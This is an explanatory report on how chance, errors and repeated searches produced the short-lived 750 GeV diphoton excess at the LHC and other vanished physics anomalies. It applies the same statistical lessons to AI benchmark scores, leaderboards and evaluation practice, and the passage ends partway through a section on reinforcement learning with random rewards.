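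Sanz disagreed and called this explanation "the citation myth". In her view, papers on anomalies are "damaged goods" that other physicists discount, and theorists who chase anomalies knowingly risk their reputations and job prospects. Nobody in this argument compared the careers of theorists who joined in with the careers of those who didn't, so it is hard to say who was right. Both views could be right, since citations could be easy to collect and still count for less with a hiring committee.

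### Four papers in *Physical Review Letters*

In April 2016, when the excess was still unconfirmed and theorists had posted more than 250 papers about it, *Physical Review Letters* published four together. Its editor Robert Garisto explained the choice in an editorial, *Theorists React to the CERN 750 GeV Diphoton Data* (2016). According to Physics World's *Theorizing about the LHC's 750 GeV bump* (2016), the editors chose to publish "a small sample" of the submissions and sought informal advice on which to pick. They wanted to give readers a sense of what new physics the data would require "if confirmed".

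The four papers proposed quite different things:

- Gang Li and colleagues proposed a heavier relative of the Higgs boson that both forms and decays through other new particles. *Diphoton bump at LHC leads to generation of hundreds of theoretical papers* reports Garisto's remark that ideas of this kind were among the most popular.
- Yuichiro Nakai and two colleagues proposed a particle similar to a pion (a light particle made of a quark and an antiquark), bound by a new strong force.
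- Christoffer Petersson and Riccardo Torre proposed the sgoldstino, a particle from a less studied version of supersymmetry.
- Won Sang Cho and colleagues argued that there might be no 750 GeV particle at all, and that much heavier particles could be decaying into two photons plus something else.

This was a sensible way to handle so many papers, since the editors chose the papers as examples and acknowledged that the data might not hold up. It had little effect on the total, because theorists could post papers online without any journal's approval and other journals accepted many of them. The *Journal of High Energy Physics*, for example, had published the 45-page paper in March.

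### Was it a waste?

Falkowski thought that theorists had not committed "major missteps". He considered their reaction proportionate, since a seemingly reliable clue had finally arrived. He admitted that physics did not need 500 papers on it, but suspected that a smaller share of them were useless than is usual for theory papers. He complained mainly about their long reference lists, which make citation counts a worse measure of influence. He did not blame the experimenters, who in his view had played down the excess in their official communications.

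Dorigo disagreed about the experimenters and blamed ATLAS and CMS more than the theorists, because both had saved the photon pairs for the end of their December talks and so drawn attention to them. He criticised the theorists for rushing to collect citations and discussing the same concept over and over, but thought they were "not to blame too much", because jumping on hints is their job. The experiments' written statements were cautious but the staging of the talks was not, so both accounts can be true. Dorigo also concluded that even four sigma is not enough.

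The harm to other research is harder to judge. Dorigo wrote that the excess had overshadowed many genuine and interesting results, and that even the most respectable theorists had dropped everything else to work on it. Sanz asked whether ambulance chasing puts other areas at a disadvantage, but she mostly defended her colleagues. *Particle physics facing a pandemic* (2021), a study of publishing trends, found a small peak in particle-physics publications in 2016 and attributed it to the excess. This suggests that at least some of the 500 papers added to other work instead of replacing it, although we can't tell from a count of papers what their authors would otherwise have been thinking about.

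A reader who commented on Falkowski's post made the stronger objection that science would have lost nothing if theorists had waited half a year, because everyone knew that much more data would arrive within months and CERN's plans did not depend on the theorists. Another reader had already defended them with the example of solar neutrinos. Theorists had written hundreds of papers about a puzzling shortage of these particles when the evidence was weaker than for the 750 GeV excess, and had pointed out that one explanation could be tested with neutrinos from nuclear reactors. The KamLAND experiment did the test and confirmed the explanation.

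Early theory can help in this way when it gives experimenters something new to measure. Theorists did this for the 750 GeV excess by working out which other decays to look for and how to tell the possible particles apart. But a few dozen papers would have been enough for that, and the neutrino example does little to justify the last few hundred.

Some of this work did not depend on the excess being real. For example, the theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak force links the photon to the Z boson. Strumia's review shows that the type of particle most theorists had in mind would therefore also have to decay into other pairs, such as a photon and a Z or two Zs, at least 28% as often as into two photons. Experimenters could use the same reasoning to check a similar bump at another high mass.

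Sanz listed other ideas that theorists had developed or revived, including light versions of the gravitons that appear in theories with extra dimensions, larger families of Higgs particles in supersymmetry, and new heavy quarks with possible links to dark matter. Falkowski said he had learned a lot of exciting physics. A commenter on his post thought physicists had learned very little and had mostly been "re-animating their favourite zombies". Sanz's list partly supports that complaint, since several of its entries extend theories that were already popular before December 2015.

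## How did new data settle the matter, and do such anomalies usually vanish?

ATLAS and CMS settled the matter by repeating nearly the same searches on about four times as much data. Physicists measure collision data in *inverse femtobarns* (fb⁻¹), and the number of events from any process grows in proportion to the amount of data. ATLAS had used 3.2 fb⁻¹ from 2015 and now had another 12.2 fb⁻¹ from 2016, the last of it recorded less than three weeks before the Chicago conference. CMS had used 3.3 fb⁻¹ and now had another 12.9 fb⁻¹.

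The searches had to stay nearly the same for the test to be fair, because analysts who change their rules after seeing the data can erase a bump as easily as create one. In *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016), CMS kept the photon selection from its June paper. ATLAS also followed its earlier method closely, but it reprocessed the 2015 collisions with improved software to treat the two years as one dataset.

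### How large a real signal should have been

Suppose a particle adds S photon pairs to a background of B pairs. The background typically varies by about √B, so the significance is roughly S/√B. With k times as much data, S and B both grow by a factor of k, and the significance becomes

kS / √(kB) = √k × S/√B.

For ATLAS, k was 12.2/3.2, or about 3.8. A real signal of the size first fitted should therefore have reached about 3.9 × √3.8, or 7.6 sigma, in the 2016 data alone. The same calculation for CMS starts from 2.9 sigma and gives 5.7 sigma. Either result would have been a discovery and would have needed almost no correction for a trials factor, because the mass to check was already known.

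### The winner's curse

Even someone who was sure the particle existed should have expected less than 7.6 sigma. An effect that people notice because it is large is probably smaller than it looks, a tendency known as the *winner's curse*. Chance raises some measurements and lowers others, and the raised ones are more likely to attract attention.

A hypothetical particle might give ATLAS a 2 sigma bump on average in the 2015 data. Chance moves the observed significance up or down by about one sigma, so the bump would exceed 3.5 sigma in about 7% of repetitions of the experiment. In those repetitions it would average 3.9 sigma, almost twice its true size. In most of the others, it would attract little attention.

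The 2016 data were enough to settle the matter even after allowing for this. The invented particle would have produced an excess of 2 × √3.8, or about 3.9 sigma, in the new ATLAS data, the same significance as in 2015 although the measured signal would have been half as large. A result exactly at the background level would have been nearly four sigma below the level expected with the particle, and a result one sigma above background would have been about three sigma below it.

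A particle with a signal that averaged 1 sigma in the 2015 data would have averaged only about 2 sigma in the 2016 data, so the new data could not rule it out. But if such a particle existed, most of the original bump would still have been chance.

### What the two experiments saw

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Local significance in 2015 (13 TeV) | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Expected in 2016 if the signal was real and as large as first fitted | 7.6 | 5.7 |
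| Seen in 2016 at the same mass | within 1 sigma of background | no excess |
| 2015 and 2016 data combined | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The combined ATLAS figure is the largest anywhere between 700 and 800 GeV, and the bump behind it is near 710.

Part of the ATLAS excess disappeared before ATLAS added the new collision data. Reprocessing the 2015 data reduced the local significance from 3.9 to 3.4 sigma and moved the best-fitting mass from 750 to 730 GeV. *Search for scalar diphoton resonances with 15.4 fb−1 of data* (2016), the ATLAS note on the new results, attributes the change mainly to two photon pairs. A better energy calibration moved the mass of one pair from 757 to 722 GeV. The other pair was excluded because the software no longer treated a nearby particle track as part of one of its photons, so that photon failed the requirement to be isolated from other particles.

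ATLAS also calculated that the signals measured in 2015 and 2016 differed by 2.7 sigma, assuming a particle with the mass and width of the 2015 bump. This is much less than 7.6 sigma because the 7.6 was calculated as if the signal first measured were exact, when it was uncertain by roughly 30%.

The new data had bumps at other masses. The largest in the 2016 CMS data was near 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma. When CMS added its 2015 data, the largest bump was near 1,300 GeV, and when it also added the 8 TeV data, the largest was near 900 GeV. The largest in the combined ATLAS data was at 1,600 GeV. All of these bumps had global significances below one sigma. At 750 GeV, the significance in the CMS data, including the 8 TeV data, fell from 3.4 sigma to 1.9.

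Both collaborations had worded their first results carefully. In January 2016, the ATLAS physicist Delmastro gave the global significances as 2.3 sigma for ATLAS and 1.2 sigma for CMS in *ATLAS and CMS high-mass diphoton resonance searches at 13 TeV*, and commented, "No reason to get (too) excited!" CMS called the excess "modest" in June.

Their reports on the new data differed more. ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) described the 750 GeV excess as "not confirmed", gave the 2.7 sigma disagreement and suggested an upward fluctuation in the 2015 data. It added that a collaboration that does so many searches is bound to see some excesses by chance. The abstract of the CMS paper, which followed in September, reports no significant excess but doesn't mention 750 GeV. The drop from 2.9 sigma to 0.8 is given in the results instead. The ATLAS wording is more useful to someone who remembers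 only the original claim.

### Errors that more data would not have removed

A review from that November, *The LHC di-photon excess at 750 GeV* (2016), drew the lesson that "only a high level of significance can be trusted". But some results with much higher significance have also turned out to be wrong.

An anomaly can turn out to be chance, an error or a real effect. More data exposes a chance bump, because the bump fades, but it does not separate errors from real effects. If physicists have underestimated a background, they will underestimate it in every new batch of data too, and the false signal's significance will grow with the square root of the amount of data, just as a real signal's would.

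The best-known example is OPERA, an experiment in Italy that timed neutrinos sent from CERN. In 2011 it reported that they arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a six-sigma effect. Science 2.0's *True and False Discoveries* recounts that a loose cable had shifted the timing by 60 nanoseconds. The fault was still there when OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, so it got the same result. A neighbouring detector, ICARUS, measured a speed compatible with that of light.

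The BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole, by contrast, detected a real pattern whose source was unclear. In March 2014 its team reported a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, at more than five sigma, and interpreted it as a trace of gravitational waves from the universe's first moments. But dust in the Milky Way can produce a similar pattern, and BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, which made the two sources hard to tell apart. In early 2015 a joint analysis with the Planck satellite, which had mapped the dust at higher frequencies, found no significant evidence for the gravitational waves. Several more years of observation at the original frequency would mostly have produced a more precise measurement of the dust.

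At the LHCb experiment, more data strengthened a mistaken result. LHCb compared how often a type of B meson (a particle containing a bottom quark) decays into a kaon plus two muons with how often it decays into a kaon plus two electrons. The Standard Model predicts nearly equal rates, but LHCb measured a ratio of about 0.85. The discrepancy grew from 2.5 sigma in 2019 to 3.1 sigma in March 2021 because LHCb had more data and the ratio had not changed. In December 2022 the collaboration re-analysed the same collisions and found agreement with the Standard Model. The earlier analysis had underestimated how often other particles were misidentified as electrons.

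The same thing happened at CDF, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago. In 2011 its data showed a four-sigma bump at 145 GeV in pairs of jets produced with a W boson. *Extraordinary Claims* (Dorigo, 2016) reports that the bump grew as more data came in, and that physicists later traced it to two misunderstood backgrounds.

Sometimes physicists reject a result without finding the mistake. DAMA, an experiment that looks for dark matter, reported a yearly variation in its event rate at 8.9 sigma. Hooper writes that very few of his colleagues believe it has detected dark matter, because other experiments have nearly ruled out that explanation. Chance is not a serious possibility at 8.9 sigma either, which leaves some unknown error.

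Large errors are more common than the normal curve implies. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. Five-sigma disagreements between measurements of the same quantity were up to 100,000 times as frequent as the curve predicts. A sigma figure is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a mistake, and the best protection is a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's equipment or assumptions. The 750 GeV excess had partly met this standard, because two separate detectors had recorded it. Chance was a likelier explanation than a mistake, and physicists could test it by collecting more data.

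### Hints that grew

In December 2011, ATLAS and CMS reported hints of the Higgs boson near 125 GeV. The local significances were 3.6 sigma at ATLAS and 2.6 at CMS, the same figures that most news reports gave for the 750 GeV excess four years later. By July 2012, with more data, the Higgs significances had risen to 5.0 and 4.9.

Nobody could have told these two pairs of hints apart by their local significance, but the Higgs boson had other support that the 750 GeV particle lacked. Theory predicted the Higgs and, for any given mass, how often it should decay into each kind of particle. Earlier searches had also excluded most of the other masses it could have had.

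Another hint grew with more data. In 2019, while searching for heavier relatives of the Higgs boson that decay into a top quark and its antiquark, CMS found an excess near 400 GeV. Its local significance was 3.5 sigma and its global significance 1.9, slightly less than the ATLAS figures for 750 GeV. With nearly four times as much data, CMS found an excess of more than five sigma close to the *threshold*, the minimum energy needed to make a top quark pair. The 2019 excess was probably an early sign of it. ATLAS confirmed the threshold excess in July 2025 at 7.7 sigma.

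Most physicists think the strong force briefly binds the quark to the antiquark before they decay, an effect theorists predicted decades earlier. So the excess was real, but it probably doesn't come from a new elementary particle.

### How many anomalies survive?

There seems to be no systematic count of how many three-sigma anomalies survive. Dorigo's talk has an informal one, a list of 14 prominent claims that he chose himself:

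| Claimed significance (rounded) | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 2 | 0 |
| 4 sigma | 0 | 4 |
| 5 sigma | 4 | 0 |
| 6 sigma | 0 | 4 |

In his 2014 post, he joked that only odd numbers of sigma are trustworthy and that this did not bode well for BICEP2. He also offered a serious explanation for the pattern. Physicists rarely publish a three-sigma result unless they already expect the effect, and five-sigma results tend to come from experimenters who were looking for something and waited until they reached the threshold. Four-sigma results are often surprises. Six-sigma ones are bigger surprises that nobody was watching for when they passed five, and they often come from errors.

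The list is too small and too selective to give a survival rate. It also counts the top quark and the Higgs boson twice each, once as a hint and once as a discovery, so the six true claims concern only four effects. The Standard Model predicted all four but none of the effects in the eight false claims, so in this list prior expectation was a much better guide to the outcome than the number of sigma.

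Arithmetic also suggests that most unexpected three-sigma bumps should vanish. In Symmetry's *New discovery or just another bump?*, the physicist Robert Cousins estimates that 800 broad searches would probably produce at least one three-sigma bump by chance. The odds of such a bump arising by chance in any one place are 1 in 741, so 800 searches would produce about one even if each looked in only one place.

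*Mapping LHC BSM Excesses* (Soffi, 2026) gives a much larger list, though it does not record outcomes. Soffi screened 1,987 documents from ATLAS, CMS and LHCb and catalogued 279 excesses, nearly all with a local significance of at least two sigma. A search with 40 separate places where a bump could appear would have about one two-sigma excess on average by chance, so 279 is not surprisingly many, and the experiments have probably seen many more than they gave figures for. The catalogue links excesses to searches by other experiments that could test them, and Soffi plans to update it every two or three months. Someone could follow each entry to its later searches and count how many excesses survived.

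Physicists disagree about whether these vanished anomalies are a problem. Junk and Lyons, in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), argued that particle physics results are generally reliable, thanks to blind analysis, strict internal review and the five-sigma rule. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, replied that they had ignored "an elephant in the room": anomalies that attract a lot of work and then vanish. He called these "annual events" that waste time and damage credibility even if nobody announces a discovery. The two sides were largely counting different things, since the five-sigma rule limits false discoveries but does not stop theorists from writing 500 papers about an anomaly that was never claimed as a discovery.

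Fowlie partly blames the p-value, which usually makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Under mild assumptions, a p-value of p can favour a new effect by a factor of at most

1 / (−e p ln p),

where e is about 2.718. For p = 0.05 the limit is about 2.5. Someone who began with even odds should therefore still give at least a 29% chance that there is no effect. For the ATLAS global p-value of 0.018, the limit is about 5, close to the Bayes factor of 4.6 that Fowlie had calculated from the 2015 data.

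Several excesses are still unresolved. CMS searched for a heavy particle that decays into a Higgs boson and a second, lighter new particle, and found an excess for masses of 650 and 90 GeV. Its local significance is 3.8 sigma, and CMS says only that the global significance is below 2.8 sigma. The largest excess in the corresponding ATLAS search was at 575 and 200 GeV. ATLAS has since published a search that uses more data and covers the CMS masses. Soffi lists that search as a place to check the CMS excess but does not say whether the excess survived.

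Another excess has lasted longer than the one at 750 GeV. *Unveiling Hidden Physics at the LHC* (2021), a review of anomalies at the time, discussed a possible Higgs-like particle near 96 GeV, and physicists were still following up excesses near 95 GeV in 2026. In photon pairs, CMS sees an excess with a local significance of 2.9 sigma and a global significance of 1.3 sigma, while ATLAS sees a much weaker one. The 750 GeV excess was settled quickly because the LHC was just starting up at a new energy and the data quadrupled within months. The experiments now have so much data that quadrupling it takes many years.

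## How easily does chance produce a striking AI score?

Someone evaluating an AI model can often double the data behind a result in an afternoon by running the test again. The extra runs reduce the variation that comes from the random choice of words in each answer, but not the variation that comes from the choice of test questions or the training seed. The score also depends on the prompt, the harness, the grader and the exact version of the model. Anyone who can vary these things has many chances to find a striking score.

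### Which questions went into the test

If a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its score on n questions will typically differ from p by about one *standard error*:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

AIME 2024, a popular mathematics benchmark, has 30 questions from a competition for American school students, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that can answer half of all such questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. If the model scores 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 68%.

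The advice to print such error bars next to language-model scores goes back largely to Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller complained that developers put the highest score in bold without checking whether its lead was statistically significant.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on 80,000 simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails most obviously for a perfect score. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the error bar, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

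Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or an older formula, the Wilson interval. For a perfect score on 30 questions, the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%. For 15 correct out of 30, it is 33% to 67%, almost the same range as the usual method gives. The choice of method therefore matters most for models that get nearly everything right or wrong.

### Why repeated runs help only so far

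A model's random choice of words makes its score vary even when the questions stay the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed for generating answers. They found variation of up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on a 40-question benchmark. They call this variation a standard deviation, but 15 points is probably closer to the gap between a model's best and worst runs. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so if the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score cannot exceed 9.1 points, and no AIME 2024 standard deviation in their results table does. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

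Averaging removes the noise from random answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller writes the variance (the square of the standard error) as a sum of the two:

variance = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from one question to another, W is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of runs. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For a 30-question test the formula then gives:

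| Number of runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 |

Only more questions can bring the error below 5.3 points.

Some evaluators set the model's *temperature*, which controls how often the software picks a less likely word, to zero so the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Miller advises against using this setting to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would then always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. In his example this triples V, and more runs cannot reduce it.

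Error bars that ignore the choice of questions can be far too narrow. The blogger cstorm125 (2026), in *Benchmaxxing Series*, simulated eight runs of a model on 4,000 questions and calculated a 95% interval in three ways. Resampling the questions gave ±1.58 points, while resampling only the runs gave ±0.81. The third method divided the second method's standard error by the square root of the number of resamples, which was 30, and gave ±0.12. But the analyst can choose any number of resamples, and adding more provides no new information. With this third method, two identical models appeared to differ significantly about 40% of the time.

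### Comparing two models

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better. If each model's score has a standard error of 9.1 points and the models answered different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 9.1, or 12.9 points. One model would need to lead by about 25 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

A *paired comparison* does better by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty partly cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

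√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁ SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12.9 points fall to 9.1 and a lead of about 18 points is enough. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, since it requires no extra tests.

Small improvements are still hard to detect. In cstorm125's simulation, one model was truly 1 point better than another, but a paired test on a single run of 4,000 questions detected the difference only about 38% of the time. In the two of the first five trials where it did, the measured gain was about 2 points, twice the real one, which is another example of the winner's curse.

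Pairing does not solve the problem of clustered questions. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. If the answers about each passage were always all right or all wrong, 3,000 questions about 300 passages would provide only as much information as 300 separate questions, and the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the simple one. Miller found that allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark, and nearly doubled it on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction also gives unreliable intervals when the benchmark is small, and they use a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

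### What an error bar should cover

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on how to run and report benchmarks and asked for comments, as its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes. In February it published a statistical guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) showed how to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers.

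The guide distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on all similar questions. In Miller's example with ten runs, the standard error on 30 questions is 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.8 for generalized accuracy. A lead can therefore be significant for one kind of accuracy but not the other. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, this happened with some pairs of the 22 models the agency evaluated.

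Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant, because few people care about 30 particular problems. NIST favours estimating it with a *mixed model*, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI system together. This often gives narrower error bars but requires more assumptions about the questions.

None of these error bars covers the training seed. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tells authors to state which sources of variation their error bars include. Its checklist, reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), gives initialization as one example, which the training seed determines. To measure this variation, researchers have to train the model several times, which takes far more computation than running a test several times.

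### How many reported gains were noise?

In early 2025 many groups tried to improve small reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several of these models under uniform conditions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores, in percent, over ten runs for the starting model and six improved versions of it.

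| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but in the retest none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR's lead did hold up. It was 8.3 points on AIME 2024, or about 3.2 sigma counting only the random variation in answers, and almost as large on the 2025 questions.

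Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute some of the smaller gains to *overfitting*, meaning that developers had tuned their models to one test. They point out that FastCuRL gained less on the 2025 questions (4.7 points, compared with 7.6 on the other test), but the difference is less than one question out of 30. Overfitting is plausible, but two tests of this size cannot show it for a single model.

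Many larger gains held up in the retest, and small gains on small tests were the least reliable. OpenThinker, a model trained on written-out solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains in models that had not already learned to reason from a stronger model.

Each row of the table is one trained model, so DeepScaleR's result is weaker evidence for its training recipe than for the model itself.

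### Prompts, harnesses and graders

The remaining variation comes from choices the evaluator makes, knowingly or not. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature could move a model's average score by up to 15 points, and that leaving out the prompt format a model was trained on lowered its score. Running the same test on five clusters with different hardware produced differences of up to 8 points. For one model, two harnesses gave 22.2% and 17.7% on AIME 2024, but each figure averaged only three runs, so chance may explain part of the gap.

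Safety rankings can change in the same way. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared three open models of similar size, Qwen, Mistral and Yi, on five safety-related benchmarks. They varied the prompt wording, temperature, number of worked examples and scoring method. For each benchmark, the table shows the pair of models whose order was least stable and the share of settings that reversed their more common order. The last column gives the number of the six possible rankings that appeared.

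| Benchmark | Subject | Settings | Settings that reversed the usual order | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | false beliefs | 48 | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 48 | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 12 | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could have ranked the three models in any order using only ordinary settings. Li and colleagues conclude that a claim like "model A is safer than B" describes a model together with its harness.

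Some of the reversals may be between models that were practically tied, because the study counts a reversal however small the gap between the models. With about 295 questions per benchmark, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 3 points. The study also covers only three fairly small models, so it does not show how stable the rankings of larger models are.

Some of the reversals came from the scoring method. One method let the model write an answer and used software to extract its choice, while the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. When Li and colleagues used only the probability method on TruthfulQA, the three models came out in the same order in all 12 settings. When they used only written answers, a pair of models still switched order in up to 36% of settings.

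They also ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages were again grading different things under the same benchmark name. For example, one compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, while another compared the full text of the answers. Rerunning the test with only one package would not have revealed the difference.

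### The trials factor in AI tests

The trials factor in physics has a close counterpart here. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models on 20 independent tests and calls a difference significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

An evaluator who tries five benchmarks, four prompts, three checkpoints and two metrics has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 results. If there are no real differences, six of them will be significant at the 5% level on average, and about three of those will favour the new model. The results are correlated because they share questions and models, which changes the chance of getting at least one false alarm but not the average number.

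Picking the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model and reports the best score. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about two standard errors too high. If the true level is 50% and each variant answers its own set of 30 questions, the best one should score about 68%. If all 27 answer the same 30 questions, the choice of questions affects them all alike, and only the randomness in their answers separates their scores. In Miller's example, that randomness gives a standard error of 7.5 points, so the best variant would still score about 15 points too high.

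### Twenty-seven private variants

The number 27 comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests. They reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could publish the best result and withdraw the others, and Singh and colleagues argued that this inflated the ratings of a few large companies. (The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the number but attributes it to "one provider".)

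They also noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one available to the public. Error bars do not account for this last source of variation, because the score may be accurate but belong to a different model.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a rating by more than 100 points. The simulated gain depended on how widely the variants' scores were spread, and LMArena said the critics had chosen that spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

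The operators seem to be right that 100 points is too much for chance alone. The scores of 27 equally good variants would need a standard error of about 50 points for the best one to gain that much by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1054, and LMArena reports an error of ±27 for the first. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points and the best of 27 would gain about 28. With more votes, the gain would be smaller. But a gain of 11 or 28 points could still change the order of closely ranked models.

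LMArena also pointed out that variants are not all equal, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. This is true, so some of the winner's lead is usually real, but readers who see only one of the scores cannot tell how much.

The operators also argued that the bias disappears as users cast new votes on the released model. They promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes reduce the bias because nobody used them to choose the model, but they remove it completely only if the old votes no longer count. If the leaderboard pooled 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, a bias of 11 points would shrink to about 7.

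Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product.

### Recording the search

ATLAS could calculate a global significance because it had stated its search range and could repeat the whole search on simulated data. AI evaluators seldom write down the range they searched. A report may give one score on one benchmark without mentioning the prompts, checkpoints and benchmarks that its authors tried first. Nobody can calculate a global significance from such a report, and its authors may not remember everything they tried.

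If evaluators logged every run, readers would know when a score was the best of 27 and could allow for that or look at the other 26. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the results of all private variants permanently and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. With a complete log, evaluators could also imitate the ATLAS simulations by putting two copies of the same model through the whole search and counting how often one copy appeared to win. However, a log would miss informal trials that people ran and forgot.

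A *held-out test set* makes the correction unnecessary. The developer uses one set of questions to choose the best variant and a second, untouched set to measure it. The second score is a single test, however many variants the developer tried. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) demonstrated this in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* using simulated physics data. They divided the data into 25 regions and picked the one with the largest excess. The p-value was much too small when they calculated it from the same data, but correct when they calculated it from independent data.

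Splitting a fixed amount of data reduces sensitivity because it leaves less for each step. Someone with 60 questions would have to choose on 30 and measure on the other 30, with a standard error of 9 points instead of 6.5. A held-out set also becomes less useful if developers see their scores on it and try again, because it is then part of the search. One protection is to have someone else keep the questions. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

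The third remedy is *preregistration*, which means publishing the planned comparison before running it. If the plan names one benchmark, one prompt, one metric and one checkpoint, there is only one chance of a false alarm and the ordinary p-value needs no correction. CMS similarly set its rules for accepting photons in advance. Evaluators can still explore afterwards, as long as they say which results came from exploring.

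Li and colleagues came close to this in their study of safety rankings. They fixed the list of settings and the definition of a reversal in advance and kept a dated record of both. They also listed the decisions they made after seeing the results, including which comparisons to highlight.

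## Which AI capability findings drew wide follow-up and then shrank or vanished?

Well-known AI findings seem to have shrunk more often because of flawed tests than because of chance, though chance can also produce a striking score. Some effects are real but hold for fewer models than people first thought. Sometimes the models change before anyone can finish a recheck.

### Training with random rewards

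When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, a program usually rewards each final answer with 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that the training worked almost as well when the rewards were random or wrong.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, before 300 further steps of training.

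| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

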